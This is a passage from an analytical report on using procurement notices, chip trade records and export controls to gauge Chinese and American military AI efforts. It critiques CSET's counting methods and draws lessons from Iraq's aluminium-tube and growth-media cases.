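| Type of record | Number | Share marked public |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 5,620 | 48% |
| Tenders | 10,691 | 70% |
| Price inquiries | 12,931 | 95% |
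| Awards, including sole-source | 21,086 | 88% |
| All records, including other types | 66,207 | 75% |

Requirements describe what a unit thinks it lacks, and more than half were marked "confidential" or "secret". Awards were much more open, but they covered everything from toilet seats to combat drones. Outsiders may see little more than the title of a classified record. In the *South China Morning Post*, Liu described two confidential notices, one for an "airborne laser attack pod" and one for software to control a "laser attack platform". The titles showed that the PLA was interested in such a weapon, but not what it could do.

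These shares cover only projects that left a record on the procurement sites. China has historically reserved most major weapons contracts for its state-owned defence groups, usually choosing a single supplier, and CSET found no requests for major weapons in the tenders it collected. A unit that downloads a free model, or a military laboratory that writes its own software, may not need to publish anything either.

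### How CSET decided which notices concerned AI

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied award notices from 2023 and 2024. They searched for notices containing any of more than 200 Chinese terms, such as "neural network", "robot" and "swarm". They then checked each notice's title against two more lists, one of words that marked it as AI-related and one of words that marked it as something else. Separately, they gave each notice to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, along with a definition of an AI-related purchase. If the title check and the model agreed, they accepted the answer; otherwise, a person read the notice and decided.

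The AI list for titles includes "software", "data", "server", "simulation" and "analysis". The other list includes "equipment", "communication" and "supplies". Some hypothetical notices show how the steps work together.

| Imaginary notice | Title test | Likely answer from the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship-recognition algorithm | AI | AI | Counted |
| Software for processing personnel data | AI | AI | Counted, although it may contain no AI |
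| Shelves for an intelligent library | Not AI | Not AI | Left out |
| Communication equipment that learns to avoid jamming | Not AI | AI | A person decides |

The personnel software gets through because the definition is as broad as the list of title words. It covers any purchase that "may involve" developing or deploying AI, hardware that might support AI, and the collection, processing or labelling of data. Nobody reads the notice when the title test and the model make the same mistake. McFaul and colleagues checked by hand some of the information that the model extracted, but they give no error rate for the classification.

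Very short Chinese keywords can also match longer words with other meanings. The single character that CSET translates as "module" also appears in the word for "scale". On the other list, the character for "electricity" also begins the words for "electronic" and "electromagnetic", so the title of a project on electronic warfare could match both lists. In one real contract that matched both, a research institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group won $5.1 million for the "construction" of an information system using "big data". The contract was worth as much as 20 average contracts in the study, and its title doesn't mention AI.

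An analyst could reduce these errors by sorting the notices into the four groups suggested earlier for American contracts. Tsinghua University's contract for "AI adversarial virtual target generation software" for drones belongs with purchases that are mainly AI. PIESAT, a satellite-data company, won $572,622 for a "big data analysis and artificial intelligence application system", in which AI is probably a substantial part. Its $222,111 drone simulator for training belongs with the unclear cases unless the full notice mentions AI. The count of mainly-AI purchases would be smaller than CSET's total but much easier to compare with the American count.

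As with American contracts, the analyst should also check a random sample each year, drawn here from the notices nobody reviewed. Suppose 70 percent of the notices counted in 2023 concern AI, but only 60 percent of those counted in 2024 do, because companies have started putting "intelligent" in more titles. If the count rose from 1,000 to 1,200, the number of AI notices would have risen only from 700 to 720, or about 3 percent instead of 20.

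### One growth rate, with months missing

McFaul and colleagues found 2,857 AI-related award notices, of which 2,090 included a value. These contracts totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. If the other 767 had the same average value, the total would be about $730 million. However, the PLA may be more likely to omit the price for some kinds of contract than for others. Research institutions' contracts, for example, lacked a value 36 percent of the time, compared with about 21 percent for state-owned companies.

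Because a set of contracts from January to April 2023 is missing, the study compares only May to December of each year. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249:

(1,249 − 1,039) / 1,039 = 20 percent

The study reports this as 16 percent, possibly from dividing the increase by the later figure, which gives 16.8 percent. The value of the contracts grew more slowly, by 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

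Comparing the two calendar years without accounting for the gap could show a much larger change. The remaining 569 notices come from the first four months of 2023 and 2024 combined. If nearly all of them came from 2024, the count would appear to rise by about 75 percent. The 569 notices total $189.5 million, more than twice as much per notice as the rest. A few large contracts probably explain this difference, so the total value could jump in any month without a broader change in what the PLA was buying.

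Two periods give only one growth rate, which cannot show whether growth was speeding up. And if the PLA also posted 20 percent more awards for everything else, including trucks and office furniture, AI's share of its purchases would not have changed. Comparing AI awards with awards for ordinary goods would be fairly easy and would also reveal changes in publication rules. Without that comparison, the 20 percent increase is weak evidence of a build-up and does not show whether the PLA was reacting to the United States.

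The study is more useful on who supplies the PLA. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. State-owned companies still received much more money, because their contracts averaged about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for the other companies. Public notices probably exaggerate the role of newcomers, since the PLA publishes notices partly to attract new suppliers and may give secret work mostly to companies it already knows.

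### What the tenders asked for

In the second study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul applied the same classification method to tenders. They collected more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024 and read a large subset, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. They mostly left out drones, chips and training, which they plan to cover separately.

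Some requests were ambitious. One PLA buyer wanted a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a library of fake video, audio and images, built from material in at least ten languages, with tools to swap people's faces. Others were closer to ordinary security work, such as a request for over 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. The PLA also asked for software to forecast fog at sea, translate Ukrainian documents and check whether phone users had been gambling.

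One project may appear several times among the 9,000 documents, which include announcements of plans to buy and requests for prices as well as formal tenders. To calculate a success rate, an analyst has to match each award to its own tender, using the buyer, the project number and the wording of the title. Simply dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 documents would give the false impression that about a third of the projects went ahead.

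Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is emphasizing AI that would counter American advantages, particularly at sea and in space. Their evidence about the sea is fairly good. They found many requests for help finding underwater targets, including software to identify submarines from sonar data and to improve how torpedoes home in on them. The most capable submarines China would probably face in a war over Taiwan are American, so these requests make sense as preparation for fighting the United States.

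The evidence for space is thinner. The Chinese military requested algorithms to calculate satellites' orbits and to let low satellites observe higher ones, but it made few requests for AI to track objects in space. The notices about targeting in space were also unusually short. Probasco and colleagues could not always tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital calculations, and the Chinese word for "target" can also mean an object that a sensor detects.

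The researchers chose not to count requests by subject because many were vague or covered several tasks. Their claims about emphasis therefore rest on what stood out to experienced readers. Those judgments are useful but hard for anyone else to check, especially now that the original notices are no longer online. A navy will also request plenty of maritime software whoever its rival is. Maps of ocean temperature help sonar operators find submarines, but they also help fishing fleets.

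Some requests have identifiable targets other than the United States. One cyber project mentions an encryption method that Japan's government used until 2013, and another buyer wanted portable deepfake systems for Tibet. Several requests seem to concern the PLA's own soldiers. Still, the tenders are better evidence of preparation against a particular rival than most other Chinese records, including the essays about intelligentized war.

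But a program that finds American submarines is a response to the submarines, not to American AI, just as the American tool for recognizing Chinese landing ships is a response to the ships. Fedasiuk and colleagues had already found military laboratories working on undersea surveillance in 2020, before the recent boom in language models and long before Hegseth's strategy. Recent American moves in AI therefore can't have started the interest in undersea AI, which looks like a long-running response to American naval power.

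Tsinghua's software for generating virtual targets may be the closest thing in the CSET data to a purchase aimed at an opponent's AI. It might help create false targets to confuse an enemy's drones, but McFaul and colleagues think it may be for testing drones' targeting systems, which any careful developer would want to do.

### Tenders that name DeepSeek

Some tenders are easier to classify because they ask for a particular AI model by name, so an analyst doesn't have to guess whether "intelligent software" means AI. Probasco and colleagues found requests for DeepSeek's models in the tenders they studied from 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation reported dozens of such requests from just six months.

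Jamestown also estimated that the platform posts about 25,000 notices a day. At that rate it would post about 4.5 million in six months, and 60 tenders naming DeepSeek, for example, would be one in 75,000. The daily rate is hard to reconcile with other collections of similar records. The 66,207 records in the 2020 study come to about 270 a day. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by Datenna, a company that sells data on China, draws on 850,000 records since 2020, which would be only 34 days of postings at Jamestown's rate. Either the platform's count includes many small routine purchases, or researchers have collected only a small fraction of what the PLA publishes. Until someone works out which, DeepSeek's share of PLA purchases is unknown.

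The PLA has asked for other models too. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick described requests for models from Alibaba and iFlytek, and for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. In November, *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reported that, according to procurement records in the House committees' investigation, the PLA had looked into running DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on isolated networks to write software and operate AI agents. It also reported that the PLA wanted AI to write medical records, a use that CSET's counts would miss because its definition excludes medical systems.

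This pattern fits the commercial boom explanation well. Chinese companies release popular models, and PLA units ask for them along with everyone else. It could also fit a reactive race if officers were hurrying to use these models because American forces had similar ones, but a brand name in a tender can't show why they wanted the model.

A contract that names DeepSeek may also be mostly for something else. Jamestown found that 100 Trust, a private company from the coal-mining province of Shanxi, had won one of the largest. Its defence contracts, worth tens of millions of yuan, were all for AI hardware. If a unit buys $3 million of servers to run a model that anyone can download for free, the price shows what the servers cost and very little about how good the model is or how many soldiers will use it. (CSET also found requests for American-designed chips, including Nvidia's.)

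Some PLA experts doubt that DeepSeek is ready for combat. Jamestown cites specialists at an army academy who thought the larger R1 model was too big for small drones, while the smaller V3 reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Evaluators at defence research institutes also complained that test samples were small and that results were hard to reproduce on poor networks. These experts had evidently tried the model or read trial results, so their complaints are evidence that DeepSeek has been tested, but hardly evidence that it has been fielded.

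### Why the 2020 study cannot extend the series

The contract counts in CSET's two studies are hard to use as a measure of growth because CSET changed how it searched. Fedasiuk and colleagues counted 343 AI-related contracts in eight months of 2020, and the later study counted 1,249 in eight months of 2024, more than three and a half times as many. The 2020 study used 14 broad keywords and an AI research assistant called Elicit, while the later one used longer lists and a language-model check. Some of the later title words, such as "server" and "simulation", could bring in many contracts that the earlier search would have missed.

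The buyers are different too. Defence companies, research institutes and other bodies awarded about four-fifths of the public contracts in the 2020 collection, and the PLA's service branches awarded only 3,726 of 18,354. In the later study, the PLA itself was usually the buyer. Choices about what to search for and count can greatly affect the totals. Datenna found 1,617 tenders since 2020 using two keywords, "smart" and "intelligence", fewer than the number of awards CSET found in two years.

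Somebody could fix this fairly cheaply by running the newer method on the raw 2020 award data, which CSET released, and counting only the contracts that PLA units awarded. Language models have also improved a lot since GPT-4.1-mini, and a stronger one could reread both sets of notices for little money. This would give the first consistent comparison over four years, although it would still have a gap in early 2023.

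Spending estimates have changed even more than the counts. The 2020 study concluded that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about as much as the US military. Other figures in the study produce the same number. AI accounted for 1.9 percent of public contracts, equipment took 41 percent of the defence budget in the last year with detailed data, and the official budget for 2021 was $209 billion:

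0.019 × 0.41 × $209 billion = $1.6 billion

If Fedasiuk and colleagues made the estimate this way, they assumed that an AI contract costs as much as the average equipment purchase. That is doubtful because the equipment budget also pays for warships, while the typical AI contract in the later data is worth a few hundred thousand dollars. The estimate may therefore be too high, although secret purchases could raise the true figure.

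The later awards add up to about $22 million a month, compared with $240 million a month for the American obligations in the Brookings study. Depending on the method, American military AI spending is either about the same as China's or eleven times as large. Neither ratio is reliable, because the Chinese awards leave out secret work and many prices, while the Brookings search finds only contracts that mention AI by name. Chinese engineers also cost less, so a dollar may buy more software in China.

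Newer data would help more than further debate over the old figures. CSET's published counts stop in December 2024, more than a year before Hegseth's strategy, so they can't show whether Chinese purchases jumped after it. McFaul and Bresnick said in April 2026 that studies of the PLA's requests for language models and chips were forthcoming. By early October, neither was among the recent reports on CSET's website.

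### From a trial to a fielded system

Many of the tenders gave contractors only three to six months to finish. Probasco and colleagues see this as a sign of rapid experimentation and argue that it should encourage the Pentagon to speed up its own purchasing. The short deadlines suggest that PLA units want to find out quickly what works, and the small budgets suggest that the PLA doesn't expect every project to succeed. But contractors miss deadlines, so an analyst also needs to know how long the same suppliers usually take, as with the German shipyards before 1914.

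Even an on-time delivery may only be a prototype. Suppose a unit signs a contract for sonar software in March and receives the software in August. The navy might spend two years testing it on submarines or drop it in September, and the public record could look the same in both cases. Probasco and colleagues say they have no information on how well the systems perform or how far the PLA has adopted them. They also lack deadlines from earlier years, so they cannot show that the PLA has become faster. Many tenders required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which would be an odd rule if the PLA were rushing to find new ideas.

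McFaul and colleagues note that a company that does well on a public contract may gain access to invitation-only or sole-source work that the PLA does not announce. A project that disappears from the public record after one small award may therefore have failed, or it may have become important enough to hide. For this reason, the small size of the public contracts is a poor guide to the size of the whole effort, and a fall in the number of notices would not be good evidence of a slowdown.

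An analyst looking for fielding should search for the routine purchases that follow when many units start using a system, such as repairs, spare parts, extra licences, instructors and manuals. CSET's title test marks notices with "maintenance", "teaching" or "manual" in the title as unrelated to AI, along with those for drone batteries and spares. That is sensible for finding new AI products, but it tends to exclude the best signs of use. A separate search could start with the names of systems that won trial contracts in 2023 and 2024 and look for later orders from ordinary brigades, ships and air bases. Ten such units paying to maintain the same targeting software would be better evidence of fielding than another hundred requests for prototypes.

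## Chip purchases and trade records

Even a free AI model needs chips to run on, and most buyers have to import the most advanced chips because only a few factories make them. Intelligence agencies have tried to infer weapons programs from imports before. Two such attempts concerning Iraq relied on the same kind of evidence, but one was badly wrong and the other was right.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

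In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was seeking tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy, and it obtained samples after a shipment was seized abroad. The CIA decided that the tubes were most likely for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed and need strong, light rotors. That November, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Iraq* (2001) estimated that the tubes could give Iraq a working set of centrifuges within five to seven years.

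*Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's report, describes the two agencies' reasoning. They thought the alloy, dimensions, price and very exact manufacturing specifications went far beyond what a rocket needed. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which employed the government's experts on conventional weapons, also thought the tubes would make poor rockets. In 1991, Iraq had turned out to have been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected, and analysts did not want to miss a second program. In October 2002 most of the agencies called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear program.

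Experts at the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, offered the simpler explanation that the tubes were for artillery rockets. Iraq's 81-millimetre rocket used tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions, and the department pointed out that Iraq had declared a stock of more than 65,000 such tubes in 1996.

The tubes were also a poor fit for centrifuges. They were so narrow that a centrifuge made from them would have done only a fifth to a quarter as much enrichment as Iraq's own prototype from before the 1991 war. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, more than any country secretly seeking a bomb had ever operated. The walls were also too thick, and machining them down would have made the exact specifications Iraq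 asked for pointless. The price was ordinary too. Iraq paid up to $17.50 a tube, while an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less exact version.

A centrifuge program would also have needed hundreds of thousands of other specialized parts. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*, the department's experts noted that Iraq showed no sign of trying to buy them.

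The CIA could easily have tested whether the tubes were for rockets. Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. In September 2002 the agency refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said they were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story, and by then almost nothing Iraq did or said could have counted against the centrifuge theory.

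But the Department of Energy wrongly agreed with the larger claim that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program. It cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, which have many other uses, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented.

After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons program after 1991 and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. The specifications were so exact partly because of bad management. Iraq's rockets were inaccurate, senior officials demanded quick results, and engineers who had no time to find the cause tightened the specifications instead. Yet Iraq accepted rougher, home-made tubes just before the war, an inconsistency the group attributed to bureaucratic inefficiency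 and fear. Iraq already owned 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts that would have suited centrifuges better, but it was using them in its rocket program.

### A purchase that hospitals could not explain

Four years after the 1991 war, UN inspectors used import records to expose a weapons program that Iraq denied having. The UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes how, in 1988, an Iraqi import agency bought nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria. Iraq said the media were for hospital laboratories, but by its own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The purchase was about 195 years' supply, and the media were guaranteed to last only four or five years.

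The packages were also too large for hospitals, which buy growth media in packages of up to a kilogram because it spoils quickly once opened. The agency's came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The agency had not bought the kinds that hospitals used most, but it had bought kinds suitable for growing anthrax and the bacteria that make botulinum toxin. It had also acquired a dryer that could produce particles of the right size for a biological weapon, and a supplier confirmed that the agency had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax.

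Iraq called the order a one-off mistake and said rioters had destroyed 17 tons of the growth media, along with the paperwork. The inspectors knew of further purchases in 1989 and 1990. In December 1994 they had written to several governments to ask about sales to Iraq, and the news agency JTA reports that Israel sent them copies of records for ten tons of growth media. Iraq later admitted making half a million litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *New Era Threat*.

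The inspectors succeeded partly because they could compare the purchase with normal civilian demand, which it far exceeded. The same comparison for the tubes would have suggested that they were for rockets. The inspectors also found the other purchases that a weapons program would need. But they could visit Iraqi sites and demand explanations, which nobody can do at a Chinese or American military laboratory. Even with that access, they published their findings seven years after the imports, so the trade records exposed the program too late to serve as a warning.

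### Drones in arms-transfer data

Records of international arms sales have a similar delay. SIPRI's arms-transfer database lists major weapons by supplier, recipient, order and delivery. SIPRI updates it each spring, so the delivery of a large military drone in January 2026 would normally appear in about March 2027. The UN's register of conventional arms depends on annual reports from governments, and many do not send them.

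These sources help show which countries supply large drones and how quickly the drones spread. They miss most small drones, which armies often buy as civilian goods, and they have no category for AI. Two identical aircraft get the same entry even if a pilot steers one by remote control and the other can find its own targets. The supplier could also turn the first into the second with a software update after delivery.

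Arms transfer data have a more basic limitation in the running case. The United States and China make most of their own weapons and do not sell them to each other, so the data mainly show which foreign customers each has won.

### What chip trade records measure

Chips leave more kinds of trade records than drones do, but none of these records shows who uses the chips.

| Record | What it measures | Why it does not identify the user |
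|---|---|---|
| Customs data | Goods in a broad category that crossed a border | The importer may be a distributor |
| Export licence | Permission to sell up to a certain amount | The buyer may never place the order, or may rent the chips out |
| Company revenue by region | Sales by the customer's billing address or headquarters | The customer may have foreign owners or use the chips elsewhere |
| Mirrored statistics | The gap between one country's recorded exports and the other's recorded imports | The figures are national totals |

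Customs officers classify goods by codes whose first six digits are the same in most countries. The six-digit code for processors covers both laptop chips and chips for AI data centres. Some countries add more digits, but they do not all divide the category the same way.

Mirrored statistics, which compare one country's reported exports with its partner's reported imports, can point to missing trade, but gaps between the two can have other causes. Suppose one country reports exporting $1 billion of servers to another, which reports importing $1.2 billion from it. Import figures usually include freight and insurance and export figures usually do not, which might explain $50 million of the gap. Servers that left in December and arrived in January could explain some more. The rest might be undeclared exports, or goods that the two customs services classified differently.

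Like a contract ceiling, an export licence sets a maximum, and actual purchases may fall well below it. In January 2026 the Trump administration began allowing some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that American regulators required Chinese customers to use these chips only inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations, so a company that obeyed both governments could not use the chips anywhere. Counting licences as deliveries would have badly overestimated trade that year.

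Nvidia's accounts are also a poor guide to where the chips are. According to the same article, the company's annual report for fiscal 2026 described it as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, and its outlook assumed no revenue from that market. But a sale to a Chinese-owned company in the United States can count as American revenue. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found at least two such customers.

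Even a complete list of chip owners would not show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use because they rent it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless providers have to identify their customers.

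Imports can also fall while a country's total purchases rise. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that China's market for high-end AI chips would grow by more than 60 percent in 2026, with domestic suppliers taking about half. If a market grew from $10 billion to $16 billion while the foreign share fell from 60 to 30 percent, imports would drop from $6 billion to $4.8 billion. An analyst with only the customs data would report a 20 percent decline, even though total purchases had grown by 60 percent.

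### Chips sought, awarded and delivered

Chinese procurement records usually name the buyer, which gives them one advantage over customs data. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (June 2026) announced a study of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them named a specific accelerator, the kind of chip that does most AI work. Nvidia's A100 appeared in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

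*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) concludes that the controls caused shortages but did not end the Chinese military's access to the chips. The evidence that units kept requesting the chips is very good, but the evidence that they received them is weaker, as The Wire China's account of the study, *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, shows. For example, the Chinese company Sitonholy won a contract in 2022 to supply accelerators to a PLA cyber unit for 780,000 yuan (about $117,000), but the records do not show whether it delivered them. The US government sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the PLA, which makes delivery more likely but does not prove it for this contract.

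An analyst who adds up records without separating the stages of a purchase can overcount chips several times over. Suppose a laboratory requests 16 chips and no supplier bids. It repeats the request, names a winner and eventually receives eight chips. The two requests and the award notice list 48 chips in total, six times the number that arrived.

| Stage | Typical record | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
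| Sought | Tender or price inquiry | A unit wanted the chips |
| Awarded | Award notice | A supplier agreed to provide them |
| Delivered | Acceptance or payment record, or an inspection | The unit received them |
| In use | Maintenance contract, research paper | The unit still had a purpose for them |

The dates also mean that not all 540 records represent violations. American controls on the A100 began in October 2022, but WireScreen's records start in 2019, so some of the 177 A100 records may come from before the ban. The A800 records date from the year or so when exporting that chip to China was legal.

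*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, published by the non-profit research group C4ADS in July 2026, reports that Chinese universities and research institutes procured at least 56 restricted American-designed chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The chips were worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. C4ADS marks each of its four examples as either an awarded contract or only a tender. One of them, Shanghai Maritime University's request for 12 chips to help operate a container terminal remotely, had not yet led to an award. If the 56 chips include those 12, at most 44 of them had been awarded.

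The true number is almost certainly higher, as C4ADS (2026) says in its full report, because the count includes only chips that the documents explicitly mention. But adding figures from other studies to this count could include some chips twice. For example, WireScreen found that Tsinghua University awarded contracts for A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026, a period that overlaps with C4ADS's by about two and a half months.

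Few of these buyers are ordinary military units, and their links to the military vary a lot. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on missiles and military aircraft, has one of the clearer links. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters report based on 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records, found that the university bought two H200s for its management school in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan. Two chips are well within what a management school might need for teaching or research, so this purchase shows nothing like the mismatch between quantity and need in the growth media case.

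The chips may not be for AI. Another institute at the university paid for computing time on at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. In January 2024, a PLA cyber unit wanted A100-class servers that could run the password-cracking program hashcat. Both purchases could have military value, but an analyst who recorded them as AI spending would repeat the mistake of assuming that a possible use is the intended one.

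### How far 56 chips go

Nvidia's replies to the WireScreen study focused on scale. A spokesperson told The Wire China that it was silly to suggest the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", because China had more than enough chips of its own for military use, "with millions to spare". Another spokesperson, John Rizzo, said that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*.

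Nvidia is right that the documented purchases are tiny compared with what a leading model requires. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in late 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using 2.788 million chip-hours in all, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). If the 56 chips in C4ADS's count were as fast as H800s and all in one place, the same training would take them:

2,788,000 / 56 ≈ 49,800 hours, or about 5.7 years

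According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI apparently trained its 2023 model GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. The same training run would take more than a century on 56 A100s.

Companies have since moved much further ahead. Epoch AI measures their computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same number of basic operations per second. At the end of 2025 it estimated that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers it studied, about 615,000. SpaceXAI's total was roughly 11,000 times the computing power of 56 H100s.

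The WireScreen records could represent many more chips, but probably still not enough. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, according to McFaul and Bresnick. If each of the 540 records had led to a delivery of that size, the PLA would have received 8,640 H100s over the whole period. That is four times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, but only 1.4 percent of SpaceXAI's computing power. Units across every major branch of the PLA would also have had to gather their chips in one place to train a large model.

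In the largest contract WireScreen found, the National University of Defense Technology agreed to pay about $55 million for a cluster of 474 connected machines. At C4ADS's average price, that sum would buy about 1,800 accelerators. The actual number could be lower, because the contract also covers the rest of the machines, or higher, if the accelerators were cheaper models. A cluster of that size might be able to train a model like V3, although a defence university could just as easily use it for weapons simulations.

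Nvidia's argument is much weaker for military work that does not involve training a leading model. The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s wanted to use existing models from DeepSeek and Alibaba in research on radar and infrared signatures. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a 9-billion-parameter model whose developers adapted it to Southeast Asian languages in about a week on eight H100s (1,350 chip-hours). A few dozen chips could therefore substantially help a unit adapt a downloaded model to its own sensor data.

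Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, may also be overstating the domestic supply. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so by that measure it did not have millions to spare. It still had far more than its armed forces are likely to need. By November 2026, a single Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had about 81,000 H100-equivalents, all of them Huawei's own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). If the PLA keeps asking for Nvidia chips by name, one reason may be that its existing software was written for them.

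The same Epoch study estimates that another 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in violation of American controls, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 56 chips in public military records are less than 0.01% of the central estimate. Nobody has shown that the rest went to the military, and companies are the more obvious customers. But with so much computing power unaccounted for, the small number in military records cannot rule out a government project to train an advanced model. Such a project could use a company's data centre or Huawei's chips and never buy an Nvidia chip in the PLA's name. Satellite images of large data centres would be a better way to look for one.

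### Export controls as signals

Governments also show how important they consider a technology when they restrict its export. American controls have been expensive for Nvidia, whose share of China's AI chip market could fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent, according to an analysts' estimate cited by Tom's Hardware. A government that accepts such a loss for one of its most valuable companies probably thinks the chips matter for security. But export controls are meant to slow another country's progress rather than speed up one's own, so they are good evidence of rivalry but only indirect evidence of a capability race.

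Washington's decision to allow some H200 sales is ambiguous evidence of a race. An administration that believed it was in an all-out race would have a strong reason not to sell its rival such chips. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that sales keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology, so the administration could also see selling as a way to compete. Chip rules have also become something to bargain over. Asia Times reported that they were expected to be on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, along with the trade framework, Taiwan and Iran.

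According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing ordered customs officers to stop H200 chips at the border to help its own chipmakers. A government that wanted the most capable AI as soon as possible would presumably have let them in. Beijing seems to have given up some computing power now to become less dependent on the United States later. This is one of the better examples of a reaction in the running case, because American controls gave Chinese buyers an obvious reason to switch suppliers. But China was already trying to make more of its own chips before 2022, so the controls probably sped up an existing policy.

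On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own, covering 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the draft would restrict the deployment of listed models abroad but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

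The choice of technologies suggests that Beijing now thinks some of its AI is worth withholding. The exemptions suggest that it still wants foreigners to use Chinese models, so it probably doesn't see every advance as a military secret. The proposal could be a response to American controls, although four years is a long delay. Beijing may also want something to trade away in negotiations.

How China enforces the rules will be better evidence than the draft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, also from October, says that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect. An analyst could compare the final list with the draft and then watch for refusals. If Beijing blocked a Chinese company's large, profitable sale of a computing cluster to a friendly country, that would be much clearer evidence of how highly it ranked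 the technology than the technology's place on a list of 23.

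## Secrecy, deception and interested sources

Purchasing records from two years are comparable only if the government publishes about the same share of its purchases in both. Governments sometimes change what they publish, and they may stage displays for a rival to see. The people who interpret the evidence often have a financial or policy interest in the conclusions, and what they publish can affect what the rival governments buy next.

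### When notices disappear

Suppose the PLA posts 100 AI notices a month one year and 60 a month the next. It may be buying less AI or hiding more of it. An analyst can start by counting notices for unrelated goods on the same site, such as furniture and tyres. If those fell from 1,000 a month to 800, the same 20% decline would leave 80 AI notices. The general decline explains 20 of the 40 missing notices, and something specific to AI probably explains the other 20.

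If notices for sonar and cyberattack software have disappeared but those for translation tools have not, secrecy is a more likely reason than a drop in buying. The PLA's sites have listed some classified projects by title alone. If the total number of notices held steady while the share listed this way grew, the PLA would be hiding more rather than buying less. Orders to repair a system whose original tender never appeared would also suggest secrecy.

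These tests need old records, which can disappear. Probasco and colleagues did not cite individual tenders because the tenders were no longer online and the material was sensitive, and they ask readers with questions about sources to contact them. The PLA may have removed the tenders because foreigners were reading them, or the site may routinely delete old notices. A daily archive could help settle this by showing whether AI tenders disappeared sooner than furniture tenders posted in the same week.

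The archive should hold each page and its attachments, saved on the day they appear, with the web address and the time. The analyst can also calculate a *hash* for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and give the hash to another organization so that others can check the copy later. The archive should include ordinary purchases too, because AI notices alone provide no basis for comparison. The analyst should also record every day on which the collection software failed. Otherwise, a gap like the one in McFaul and colleagues' award data for early 2023 could look like a pause in buying.

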